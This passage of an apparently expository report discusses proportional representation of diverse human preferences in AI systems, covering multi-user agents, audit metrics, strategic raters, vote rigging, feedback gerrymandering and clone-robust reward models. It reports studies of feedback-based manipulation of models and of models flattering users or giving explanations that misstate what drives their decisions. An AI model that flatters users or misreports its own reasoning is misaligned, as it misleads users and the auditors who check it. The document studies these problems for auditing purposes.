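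Personalisation can also work against false beliefs. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) describes an experiment in which groups of 10 to 28 people judged whether statements were true, saw one another's responses and could revise their own. Some groups also heard from a language model that had access to the correct answers and adapted its arguments to each person's preferred news sources and style. As the title indicates, this can make people's beliefs more accurate. The model tailored only its arguments, not its conclusions, which is sensible for any question with a right answer.

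*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that assistants tied closely to people's past preferences become less suitable as society changes. The assistants' answers may also shape the preferences they later learn from.

### People outside the conversation

An assistant that serves its user can disadvantage other people. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists products that already deal with others on a user's behalf, such as Pine AI, which negotiates bills by phone, and Google's "Ask for Me", which calls small businesses about prices and availability. The paper argues that the usual approach of helping whoever the assistant is talking to is wrong for such agents, because the other party's interests may conflict with the user's. Making agents more loyal to their users protects those users but not the businesses the agents call.

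Assistants that are perfectly loyal to their users can even leave every user worse off. Suppose each of 100 residents gains 1 from having an assistant phone every shop in town before a purchase, but each resident's calls make every other resident lose 0.02 through busy lines and higher prices. Each resident does better by making the calls, whatever the others do. But if all 100 make them, each gains 1 and loses 99 × 0.02, or 1.98, and ends up 0.98 worse off than if nobody had called. Everyone would benefit from a common limit, but no resident can create one by adjusting their own assistant.

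People who aren't users are harder to protect. Shop staff bear the burden of the calls but have no assistant to configure, so any weight their interests get must come from a rule that binds everyone's assistants. Competition between AI companies won't necessarily produce such a rule. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) studies when a market of providers serves users with different preferences. One of its conditions is that every user has at least one provider whose goals give that user's interests some weight. A market could meet this condition even if no provider gave any weight to the interests of shop staff.

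Users also affect one another through training. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose measuring this effect as a person's satisfaction with the model trained on everyone's data minus their satisfaction with a model trained without one contributor. Suppose three people favour A, two favour B, and the model draws one person's favourite at random. Without one of the A supporters, A's probability would fall from 60% to 50%. That supporter's participation therefore raises the satisfaction of each other A supporter by 0.1 and lowers that of each B supporter by 0.1. If every assistant learned only from its own user, these effects would disappear, but so would the benefit of pooling data. GLHF keeps both the effects and the benefit, since each person's comparison changes the lottery for everyone in their groups.

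### One assistant for several people

A family or team that shares an assistant has to divide influence again, on a small scale. Researchers call the people or organisations an agent acts for its principals. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe the assistant's task as choosing the action with the highest weighted total

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + w_N U_N

subject to rules about authority and privacy. U is how well the action serves each user, and w is that user's weight.

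Giving everyone's preferences equal weight does not produce proportional representation. Suppose an assistant plans dinner for a family of five, three of whom want meat and two of whom want a vegetarian meal, all equally strongly. If the assistant adds up their preferences, it will choose meat every night. To give the other two their choice on 40% of nights, it has to keep a record of past dinners, as Phragmén's rule requires.

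In a company, people may have unequal authority for good reasons. In one of Yang and colleagues' scenarios, a chief executive orders a halt to a project while an engineer asks the assistant to continue it, and the assistant should follow the executive. The researchers tested 26 models on resolving such conflicts, protecting confidential information and scheduling meetings:

- When users' instructions conflicted, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy in carrying them out fell from 94% to 87%.
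- Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds of requests.
- The best model at scheduling, GLM-5.3, found a valid time in 80% of cases.

Current chat formats may contribute to these failures because they have a single role for the user, so messages from several people arrive as one block of text with names attached. The tests set every user's authority and weight in advance, so they measure whether models follow a given rule, not whether they can find a fair one. Yang and colleagues warn against treating seniority as the right rule in general. They want authority to come from an explicit policy, and they want users to be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

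If each person has their own agent, the agents have to negotiate. *MPAC* (2026), which proposes a protocol for this, notes that no principal can overrule another's agent. The parties must reach an agreement, follow a rule they accepted beforehand, or turn to an arbiter. A proportional rule is a natural candidate for the rule accepted beforehand, particularly if people accept it before they know who will be in the minority.

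Fair division may require information that people want to keep private. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents divide up work for people whose preferences cannot all be met, while the agent chairing the discussion keeps asking for reasons. Stronger instructions about confidentiality reduced disclosure of private information from about 71% to 1%. If a rule weighs how badly each person wants a task, people must give their reasons or at least rate their preferences honestly. A rule that only counts approvals and past wins is better suited to a shared assistant with access to private conversations, because it needs much less information.

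The developer and the organisation that deploys an assistant are principals too. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), deciding whose interests take precedence is partly a governance question, which no technical method can answer alone.

### Who sets the limits

In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) proposed an answer before companies had widely introduced personalised chatbots. They divided decisions about a model's behaviour into three tiers, and no tier can override the one above it.

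| Tier | Who decides | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed restrictions | National or international law, applied by the company that provides the model | No terrorist content or threats of violence |
| Optional restrictions and requirements | The company that provides the model or builds an application with it | A house style, or several viewpoints on legalising cannabis |
| Personal preferences | The user | A rude or sarcastic tone |

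Kirk and colleagues expected personalisation to make assistants more useful and to represent people whom a few crowdworkers could not. They also warned of flattery, profiling and polarisation. Much of what they anticipated has since happened. Brodkey and colleagues cite ChatGPT's custom instructions, introduced in 2023, and its memory, added in 2024. Later experiments support the warnings about flattery and profiling, but there is less evidence on polarisation, and it is more mixed.

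Proportional methods could help most in the middle tier. Under the proposal, companies set this tier's rules according to their own values, although those rules may bind millions of users. A company could instead ask a representative panel to choose the rules by a proportional method, but the consequences would depend on whether the panel votes on what to permit or what to prohibit.

If a panel of 100 people uses the method of equal shares to choose ten settings that users may adjust, any ten members who agree on a setting have a claim to representation. A religious minority could therefore secure the option of religiously informed advice, which nobody else would have to turn on. If the panel used the same method to choose ten prohibitions, ten members could ban criticism of their religion for everyone. Ten such groups could each add a ban, and every user would face nine restrictions that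 their own group had not sought. Proportionality therefore suits permissions that affect only the user. For prohibitions, and for permissions that affect others, a company should require broader support or a reason that doesn't depend on the number of supporters.

Many limits are also a matter of degree, such as how graphic a story may be. Choosing between a strict and a lenient limit by lottery would make the assistant unpredictable. The panel could instead decide many such limits in sequence, using Phragmén's rule so that each group gets its way on a fair share of them, and then keep the results fixed.

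Rights are a better basis than proportional representation for limits that protect people from serious harm. A permission might let users generate harassment of a group that makes up 1% of the population. That group is too small to claim one of ten places on a slate, and its members may not be users. A right protects them regardless of their numbers. Law can also provide courts, appeals and penalties, which a panel's vote does not.

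Legal limits vary between countries and may silence minorities. A provider that enforced every national law would have to block criticism of the government wherever the law forbids it. The law also permits many harms and is slow to change. Kirk and colleagues would let models express different political views only within the limits of liberal democratic values, which goes beyond what the law requires in many countries. A company that adopts such a limit is making a political choice for its users, so it should publish the rule and its reasons, and give people a way to challenge it.

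## Measuring how proportionally a model represents people

A method that is proportional in theory can still produce a model that represents people disproportionately. For example, the language model that Kim and colleagues trained gave some groups only a small fraction of their share. An auditor can check a finished model by comparing its answers with people's answers, without knowing how the developer trained it.

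### Running an audit

An audit has six steps:

1. Choose the population and the questions before seeing any of the model's answers.
2. Put the questions to a sample of that population, and weight the responses to correct for over- and under-represented groups.
3. Put each question to the model many times, in a new conversation each time and with the settings that users get.
4. Sort the model's answers into the same categories as people's answers.
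5. Compare the two sets of shares, for the whole population and for each group.
6. Report the uncertainty of each comparison and the number of people in each group.

Step 3 can take many requests. If a model gives some answer 2% of the time, 100 requests have a 13% chance of never producing it. With 1,000 requests, the margin of error for that answer's frequency is just under 1 percentage point. Requests cost little, so the number of human respondents usually limits the audit's precision more. Wu and Bodhwani add that a report should state which kind of pluralism the audit tests and how the auditor obtained the model's answers.

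### Measuring the gap

In the example of car-free streets, suppose the auditor finds these shares:

| | Broad expansion | Expansion with exemptions | Current access |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Model | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 40 | 22 | 18 |
| Model's share divided by people's share | 1.8 | 0.27 | 0.1 |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the gaps:

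(0.40 + 0.22 + 0.18) / 2 = 0.40

This means 40% of the model's answers would have to change for the shares to match. The smallest ratio in the last row is 0.1, so supporters of current access get a tenth of their share. Kim and colleagues' proportionality level is the same kind of ratio.

An average distance, like an ensemble's calibration error, can hide the loss of a small group's preferred answer. Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which people split 70/20/10 and the model answers 70/30/0. The distance is only 0.10, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten prefers. A model that answered 80/15/5 would also have a distance of 0.10, but its smallest ratio of model share to population share would be 0.5 instead of 0.

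The smallest ratio is unreliable when an answer is rare. If 2% of people hold a view, a survey of 500 might find between 0.8% and 3.2%. A perfectly proportional model could then appear to have a ratio between about 0.6 and 2.6. Chance also affects the total variation distance. With respondents who split roughly 50/30/20, a perfectly proportional model would show an average distance of about 0.05 in a sample of 100 and about 0.10 in a sample of 30. An auditor should therefore report both measures with their uncertainty.

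Many studies use a different score when the options have a natural order, such as "very important" to "not at all important". The Wasserstein distance counts how many steps along the scale the model's answers would have to move, on average, to match people's. The alignment score is

1 − Wasserstein distance / (number of options − 1)

In the car-free streets example, the answers would have to move 0.58 steps, so the score is 1 − 0.58/2, or 0.71. A blind guess that gave each option a third of the answers would score 0.85. A high alignment score therefore means little unless the auditor also reports the blind guess's score.

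*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compares models with the World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries, and reports that GPT-5 had the highest average score of those tested, 0.86. No model matched every country well. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis in which models came closest to opinion in the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland, and did worst for Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh.

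Some good scores are coincidental. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) found that Mongolia was the second-best match for the open-weight model OLMo-3.1-32B among 66 countries and regions, although the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly across the options, so the model could score well without any information about Mongolia.

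### Describing, sampling and covering

An audit can test whether a model's answers, sampled repeatedly, match the proportions of views in the population (distributional pluralism) or whether a single answer covers the range of views (Overton pluralism). Some tests instead check whether a model can describe opinion, for example by reporting that 50% of people hold a given view. A model can do this correctly even if its own answers don't match those proportions or cover the range of views well.

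The best-known early benchmarks, OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, date from 2023. OpinionQA compared nine models with groups of Americans, using 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. On one question, 54% of respondents called more federal spending on education a top priority, 34% called it important, 8% called it a lower priority, and 4% opposed it. GlobalOpinionQA extended the comparison to other countries. OpinionQA used the probability that a model gave to each answer letter. Later researchers asked models to write down the percentages instead and found a closer match to people's answers, but this tests whether a model can describe public opinion rather than how it would answer the question itself.

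*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested models on five target distributions. The models' descriptions of a distribution were off by a total variation distance of only 0.03, but their samples, requested one at a time, were off by 0.43 to 0.52. None of the seven alternative prompts brought the distance below 0.43. Each request is separate, so a model that favours the most common answer gives it nearly every time, even if it can state the correct split.

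Liu and colleagues found the same problem with opinions. They asked three models to answer as people from particular countries. On 37% of the World Values Survey questions, the model stated the highest percentage for one answer but was most likely to give another. They also measured how evenly answers were spread on three other sets of survey questions, from 0 (always the same answer) to 1 (perfectly even). People scored 0.75. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged 0.85 when they stated percentages but 0.32 when they answered the questions.

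Liu and colleagues propose a blend of the two distributions that keeps the model's most likely answer and much of the shape of its stated percentages. Across the six models, the blend was further from human opinion than the stated percentages were (a distance of 0.34 compared with 0.29), but its top answer matched the model's actual top answer 96% of the time, compared with 72% for the stated percentages. The blend changes the measurement but not the model's behaviour. An audit of proportionality is clearer if it reports the stated percentages and the actual answers separately.

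A similar gap appears when models simulate behaviour. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 0.85 at judging which way an effect on people's behaviour would go, but 0.45 at reproducing the effect in a simulation. It was the best model at both tasks.

Training can improve sampling. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reports that one to three hours of training on a single GPU made models substantially better at sampling from distributions they had stated, including distributions of opinion. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), Jo trained Llama-3.2 1B, a very small model, on people's answers to OpinionQA. The average Wasserstein distance on new questions fell from about 0.22 to 0.13. Raising the temperature reduced it only to 0.17, because temperature can't change which answer the model favours.

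### How much of the range one answer covers

A test of coverage needs a list of the views people hold. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, built one by surveying 1,208 people who resembled the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each participant wrote their view on three of 60 questions, voted on other people's statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' answers represented their perspective. The researchers grouped people who had voted alike, and counted a group's viewpoint as covered if its members rated the answer at least 4 on average.

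Each model covered between 35% and 42% of the viewpoints. Together, the eight answers covered only 69%. Weighting viewpoints by their number of supporters raised the models' average from 39% to 48%. By this weighted measure, answers that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have scored 52%. Only DeepSeek V3 scored higher, at 53%.

Weighting each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it can change an answer's score. On a question about whether Russia is an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of eight viewpoints, but only 7% of participants held them. GPT-4.1 covered five, held by 88%. Even the weighted score doesn't show whether an answer is proportional, because it doesn't measure how much space or emphasis each view gets. All eight models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not describe current ones.

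A model can raise its coverage by listing more views, even if nobody holds some of them. Wu and Bodhwani therefore also measure validity, the share of the model's listed views that people support. If people hold six views and a model lists ten, five of which match theirs, its coverage is 83% and its validity is 50%.

Two other benchmarks use online discussions and book reviews instead of surveys. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* splits online discussions into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's answer includes. Coverage fell when the user revealed a belief, so an audit that uses only neutral prompts may overstate the coverage real users get. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares sets of models' and people's book reviews. Even when prompted with varied personas, GPT-4.1 covered at most 63% of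 the topics in people's reviews. Models covered considerably fewer of the perspectives, meaning the ways reviewers combined those topics.

### Checking many groups at once

An auditor who checks women and Black people separately can fail to notice that Black women are missing. If a search for "engineer" returns 25 white women and 25 Black men, half the results show women and half show Black people, but none shows a Black woman. Checking every combination becomes impractical as the number of traits grows. Ten yes-or-no traits give 59,049 possible groups, because each trait can be required, excluded or ignored.

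Oesterling, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval*, propose a measure for image search that looks for the worst-represented group:

MPR = the largest value, over all groups c, of |average of c in the results − average of c in the reference population|

Here c is 1 for members of a group and −1 for everyone else. If a group makes up 30% of the reference population and 10% of the results, the averages are −0.4 and −0.8, so the gap is 0.4. The auditor doesn't need to list the groups, because a standard statistical method, such as a regression or a decision tree, can search for the combination of traits that best distinguishes the results from the reference population.

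Oesterling and colleagues' algorithm uses the same search to correct the results. It picks the most relevant images, finds the group with the largest gap, adds a limit on that gap and picks again, repeating until no gap is too large. They tested it with ten searches for occupations in a collection of face photographs. Among the 50 most relevant images, an average of 21% showed Indian men and 3% showed Indian women. With the algorithm, 12% showed Indian men and 8% showed Indian women, and exactly half of all the selected images showed women.

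Measuring proportionality still requires choosing a reference population. Oesterling and colleagues cite a study of Google image searches for "CEO" in 2015, which found women in 10% of the top 100 results, although 28% of American CEOs were women. The target could be 28%, to match CEOs, or about 50%, to match the public, and the results under-represented women by either standard.

Checking many groups also produces false alarms. A group that makes up 5% of the population has an 8% chance of being absent from 50 images drawn at random, so among thousands of groups some will be missing by chance. An auditor should test whether the same group is missing across many searches. The measure also covers who appears in the results, not whose preferences the system follows. A chatbot audit could use the same method to find groups, defined by combinations of age, income and region, whose views a model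 leaves out.

### What can distort the result

Survey answers depend on the wording and order of the questions. Wu and Bodhwani warn that an apparent difference of opinion between countries may come from the translation or from how the survey was conducted. An auditor can ask the same question in several ways and check whether the conclusion holds. If rewording changes people's answers by ten points, a five-point gap between people and the model is very weak evidence of a real difference.

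Multiple-choice tests may not show how a model behaves in conversation, where users rarely give it a list of options. Matching people's answers is harder in free text. Jo also trained the small Llama model on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as "Besides books, name something people read." Before training, the model failed to produce any of the human panel's answers to about 30% of the questions. After training, that share fell only to 20% on new questions, and the model became worse at creative tasks.

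Free-text answers also have to be labelled by a classifier, which is usually another model. In the car-free streets example, the model supports current access in 2% of its answers. If the classifier mislabels 5% of the answers for each position, and labels all the misclassified answers for other positions as "current access", the measured share will be 6.8%. The smallest ratio will then appear to be 0.34 instead of 0.1. The auditor should have people label a sample of the answers, with extra examples of the rare ones.

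A model can also be an unreliable judge of whether people feel represented. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict participants' ratings on 15 political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results, but they replaced only one model's human ratings at a time. If we rank all eight models by their predicted scores, the correlation falls to about 0.26, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh place to first. The ratings also depend on the judge's instructions. Fu and colleagues changed the prompt so that an answer earned credit for including a person's view among others, and treat the result as an adjusted version of the benchmark.

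Finally, public opinion changes, so survey data can become outdated. The latest complete round of the World Values Survey took place between 2017 and 2022. If support for a policy has since risen from 50% to 60%, a model that matches current opinion will appear to be off by ten points, while one that repeats the old figure will appear exactly right. Auditors need new survey responses on subjects where opinion changes quickly.

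### The reasons behind the answers

A model can give the same answers as people for different reasons. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, studied this for organisations, which may want a model to follow their own way of deciding. They used regression to estimate how much weight an organisation gave each feature of a case, did the same for each model, and scored how similar the two sets of weights were. A score of 1 means the same pattern, 0 means no relation, and a negative score means opposing patterns.

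Ten models scored between −0.21 and 0.84 on 1,000 European Court of Human Rights decisions about fair trials. Models whose feature weights were closer to the court's also predicted its decisions more accurately. Several poorly matched models scored higher when told how the court had weighted each feature, and one model's score rose by 0.91.

Weller and Barkett conclude that models with similar accuracy can follow very different policies. In a test using credit decisions from a German bank, DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of 600 applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%, yet their accuracy was 52.5% and 48.3%. These results support the conclusion only weakly, because half of the applicants were good risks and all five models tested were about as accurate as a coin toss. Comparing approval rates would also have revealed the difference between these two models, so the results are stronger evidence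 against relying on accuracy than against comparing answers.

Unlike approval rates, the weights show which features the models relied on. The bank's past decisions had depended partly on applicants' sex and marital status and on whether they were foreign workers, so closer agreement with the bank would have meant more discrimination. When the researchers described the bank's policy to the models, the models gave more weight to ordinary financial features, such as the state of an applicant's current account, but not to these personal ones. Four of the five models gave less weight to foreign-worker status than before.

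The models' own explanations were a poor guide to these weights. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 57% of cases, although that status had little effect on its decisions once the model had the bank's policy. An auditor can test such effects by changing one detail, such as the applicant's nationality, and checking whether the decision changes. The same test can check whether a chatbot that recommends car-free streets in the right proportions overall is basing each recommendation on stereotypes about the user's name or dialect.

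## Running a proportional system in practice

A system that matches its target shares at release can stop matching them later as people learn how to influence it, the company changes its settings, and public opinion shifts.

### Exaggerated feedback

An and Du expect raters to act strategically once they know how a developer combines their judgements. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters. The first cares only about how thorough a response is, and the second only about how warm it is. The developer estimates each rater's preferences and picks the response with the higher total.

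| | Thoroughness | Warmth | Total if both are honest | Total if the first rater lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Response B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like thoroughness. This cancels their support for A, so B wins. The first rater's real satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second rater's falls from 0.5 to 0. In the worst case, a single strategic rater among many can bring average satisfaction close to zero.

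Making a method strategyproof, so that nobody can gain by lying, sharply limits the satisfaction it can guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the highest achievable average satisfaction. For a team of 40 raters, that is 2.5%. The proof relies on classic voting theorems, under which the only strategyproof rules are those that follow one person, those that choose between two fixed options, and lotteries over such rules.

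Random dictatorship is one of these lotteries, so a designer who chooses it for its proportionality also gets strategyproofness. However, it still misses good compromises. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the resulting loss has no limit in the worst case, but found only a limited loss in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. The worst case requires a few people with very strong preferences and a large majority with weak opposing ones, a pattern that was absent from these datasets.

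The guarantee also requires the designer to fix each person's weight before seeing their answers. A developer who infers groups from people's answers and then weights the groups breaks this condition, because people can change their weight by changing their answers.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that uses medians. If five raters give warmth weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and the last rater then claims a weight of 10, the average rises from 0.38 to 2.2 but the median stays at 0.3. Their method estimates a range of plausible weights for each rater, takes the median for every feature, and picks the policy that does best under the least favourable estimates. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each rater makes, so quadrupling the comparisons halves this limit.

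With k raters, n comparisons from each and d features, the gap between this policy and the best one is at most about

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second. A developer who doubles the number of raters needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total, to keep the second term constant. The method also assumes that the model can adjust every feature independently. This assumption fails when, for example, a more thorough answer has to be longer.

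Using the median gives raters less reason to lie about their preferences, but it does not give minorities proportional influence. In the 60/40 split over emojis, the median rater dislikes them, so the majority alone decides the outcome.

Developers can also pay raters in ways that encourage honest answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such schemes for subjective questions. One kind pays raters when their answers match someone else's, which is risky here because raters with unusual views earn more by hiding them. Another, the Bayesian truth serum, rewards answers that turn out to be more common than raters predicted, so an honest minority can still earn the reward.

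### Fake accounts and hand-picked raters

Proportional rules give each group influence according to its size, so creating fake participants is an obvious way to cheat. In a pool of 1,000, a group of 100 can raise its share from 10% to 40% by adding 500 fake accounts.

Small frauds do less damage to proportional shares than to a ranking. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports that a few hundred rigged votes were enough to improve a model's rank in experiments on about 1.7 million past votes. Adding 500 votes to 1.7 million would change a proportional share by at most 0.03 percentage points. But the risk is greater if a developer trains on feedback from anyone who clicks a button. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that feedback from ordinary users can cause lasting changes in a model's behaviour for everyone.

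Fake accounts can outnumber real ones when accounts cost almost nothing to create. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined reviews of AI agents on three blockchains and flagged between 59% and 91% of the reviewers as suspected fakes, based on evidence that their accounts shared a source of funds. Removing the flagged reviews left many agents with no ratings.

One defence against duplicate accounts is proof of personhood, which uses biometric data or social connections to check that each account belongs to a different person. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that this does not work for AI agents, because an operator can copy them at almost no cost. If agents vote on people's behalf, the system should therefore count the people behind them. Inviting a random sample is safer than accepting volunteers, because an attacker can't choose to be invited.

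*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes testing users whose identity nobody has checked. The system shows them answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and gives more weight to users who prefer the stronger one. This can catch users who click carelessly, but it could also reduce the weight of a minority that dislikes the stronger model's style. A developer should run the test only on questions that have correct answers.

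Whoever assigns the rating work can manipulate the results even if every rater is real and honest. Suppose Alice tends to judge health advice unsafe, and Bob tends to judge political answers unsafe. If Alice gets the health questions and Bob gets the political ones, the model will learn that both kinds of answer are unsafe. Swapping the assignments would teach it that both are safe, without changing how much work each person does. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) tested this on existing data. In one test, 104 people each judged three chatbot responses. Using people's past judgements to choose the assignments raised the share of new responses that the model labelled unsafe from 16% to 72%. In three other tests, the increase was only 5 to 9 percentage points, and one of these results could be due to chance.

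A developer can shift a model's scores by choosing who judges what, and a public rule that fixes some assignments in advance limits this power. In a test with ratings of road hazards, Liu and colleagues trained one model on assignments meant to raise its scores and another on assignments meant to lower them. The models' scores differed by 7.0 points on a 100-point scale, and by 2.8 when a rule that ignored people's judgements fixed half the assignments. Counting how many people from each group took part would not reveal this influence, so an auditor also needs to know who judged what, how the developer assigned the work, and what information the developer used to do so.

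### Near-copies that change the winner

Someone who chooses which responses are compared can change the result without influencing the raters. Suppose 60% of people prefer C to A, 60% prefer A to B, and people split evenly between B and C. On average, C wins 55% of its comparisons, A 50% and B 45%, so RLHF without a penalty produces a model that always gives C. If two near-copies of B are added, 60% of people prefer A to each of the three versions, so A's average rises to 55% while C's falls to 52.5%. The model then switches to A, although 60% of people still prefer C to A.

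This can happen by accident, because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that standard reward models are vulnerable to near-copies. Their proposed correction places all possible responses in a space where similar ones are close together. Each response in the data gets a weight equal to the fraction of that space closer to it than to any other response in the data. Near-copies then share roughly the weight one response would have had. In the example, the three versions of B would count as one, and C would win again.

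Procaccia and colleagues tested the correction on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to simulate three types of rater who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. When they added near-copies, the topic that the standard reward model scored highest changed from romance to art. With the correction, the scores barely changed. The test covers one prompt and simulated raters, and the researchers do not know how often near-copies cause trouble in real training data.

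Exact copies of a response do not change the result of NLHF, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can. They add that correcting for near-copies depends on how the developer measures similarity. This choice could harm a minority. For example, if the measure treats a religious and a secular message of condolence as near-copies because most of the words match, the correction will reduce the weight of both. Developers should ask members of the affected groups which differences matter before merging or down-weighting responses.

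### Different answers to the same question

A system that draws its answers at random will contradict itself. If stakeholders are split 60/40, two people who ask the same question get different answers 48% of the time. One person who asks five times has a 92% chance of getting the minority's answer at least once.

Random variation in a model's answers is harmless and often welcome for stories, images and dinner ideas. It is a nuisance for advice, because a user who gets opposite recommendations on different days has reason to trust neither. It is unfair for decisions about people. If a benefits office uses a model to judge whether irregular earnings count as income, two claimants in the same position could get different results. Claimants who know that results vary could also reapply until they are approved, which rewards persistence and inside knowledge.

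With fixed assignment, the system can use a person's account number and the topic to choose which position to give them, so that each person always gets the same position on that topic while 60% of users get one position and 40% the other. The assignment should cover all related questions, or the model might support compulsory military service in one conversation and call it unjust in the next. Each topic should be assigned separately, so that nobody gets the minority's answer on everything. But two neighbours can still get different answers, and a system without accounts cannot recognise a returning user.

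A slate avoids the inconsistency by showing everyone the same set of views. It suits questions that the user decides. When the system has to decide, as in the benefits office, the groups can share influence over a fixed rule instead.

### The cost of extra models

Consulting several models takes more computation per answer. A system that makes one call to choose ten simulations, ten calls to get their views and one to combine them uses 12 calls instead of one. The ten simulations can run at the same time, so the delay is closer to that of three calls.

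Most requests do not need this treatment. If the system uses it for only the 2% of questions on which people disagree strongly, the average rises from 1 call per request to 1.22, plus the computation needed to detect those questions. The company can also prepare slates for common questions in advance. But the detector has a lot of influence, because a minority whose disagreement it misses gets no representation on that question. Auditors should test it separately on questions that matter to small groups.

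A shortage of data can limit a proportional system more than a shortage of computing power. Halpern and colleagues note that a separate model for every user is infeasible because each user provides too little feedback. Models for groups need fewer judgements from each person, but the developer has to keep collecting them as opinions change.

### Political and religious data

To represent people's politics or religion, a system may need to know or infer them. Such data can expose people to discrimination, even if the system infers them wrongly. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data that reveal political opinions or religious beliefs unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

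Matching a population's shares requires only totals, so a developer can often avoid storing anyone's views. One way is randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s. Each person answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with a probability of 75% and gives the opposite answer otherwise, using a private random draw. If 10% of people hold a view, about 30% will report it:

0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 90% = 30%

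The developer can work backwards from 30% to 10% without knowing whether any particular answer was true. But the estimate is less precise than one from direct answers. In this example, the survey needs about nine times as many people to be as accurate, which makes the method hard to use for small groups.

Some methods need individual records. Phragmén's rule depends on how often each voter has won, and a personalised assistant depends on what its user wants. Developers can replace names with codes, keep the records separate from users' conversations, and delete them when the series of decisions ends.

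Detailed records also help anyone who wants to manipulate the system. In the road hazard test, Liu and colleagues varied how many past ratings the person assigning the work could link to each rater. The gap between the two models grew from 2.3 points with 16 ratings per rater to 7.0 points with 288. Collecting less personal data therefore protects the result as well as the raters.

### Preferences that change

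When opinions shift, a developer can update an ensemble by changing how much weight each model gets, whereas a single model has to be retrained. But a developer who adjusts the weights after every poll will often be reacting to sampling error. Averaging several polls makes the weights steadier but slower to reflect real changes.

Some changes in ratings come from raters' circumstances rather than a lasting change of view. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for shifts in raters' state that could bias their judgements. Repeating some comparisons with the same people at different times would help separate temporary shifts from lasting ones.

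The system may also cause the changes it measures. An and Du note that a deployed system influences the feedback it later receives. Suppose 60% of people hold view A and 40% hold view B, and each year one person in ten adopts the view they hear from a chatbot. If the chatbot always gives A, support for B falls from 40% to 14% in ten years. A new survey would then seem to justify ignoring B. If the chatbot gives each view in proportion to its support, the shares stay at 60% and 40% on average. Proportional answers therefore entrench the majority less, though they can also preserve a mistaken view.

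A developer can look for signs that the system is changing its users' opinions by also surveying similar people who do not use it. If opinion changes much faster among users than among non-users, the system may be responsible.

### Who controls the settings

Whoever chooses the population, weights and exclusions can decide much of the outcome before anyone votes. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their method concentrates power in the people who set its weights and limits. But outsiders can challenge those weights more easily than the ones in ordinary RLHF, which are implicit.

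For outsiders to check a proportional system, the developer has to publish:

- the population, how it recruited people, and how many took part from each group;
- the voting rule and the weights, with dates and reasons for every change;
- the excluded preferences, the reason for each exclusion, and how to appeal;
- how it assigned raters to responses.

An independent auditor should rerun the voting rule on the individual ballots, with names removed. Access to the ballots should be confidential, because publishing them could identify people with rare combinations of views. For lotteries, the developer can commit in advance to using numbers from a public draw, so that it can't quietly repeat the lottery until it likes the result.

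To check whether a system is proportional, outsiders need to see how its principles are weighted as well as the principles themselves. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned the document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave into 329 criteria. They used 89 of these to score responses and trained three open-weight models on the highest-scoring responses. Changing only the weights on liberal and conservative arguments shifted the models' political lean, including on topics not in the training data. The written principles stayed the same, so an outsider who saw only those could not have detected the change.

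### What developers have done with public input

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked approximately 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the sample was roughly representative of US adults by age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis, an online platform for public discussion, to vote on existing rules or add their own.

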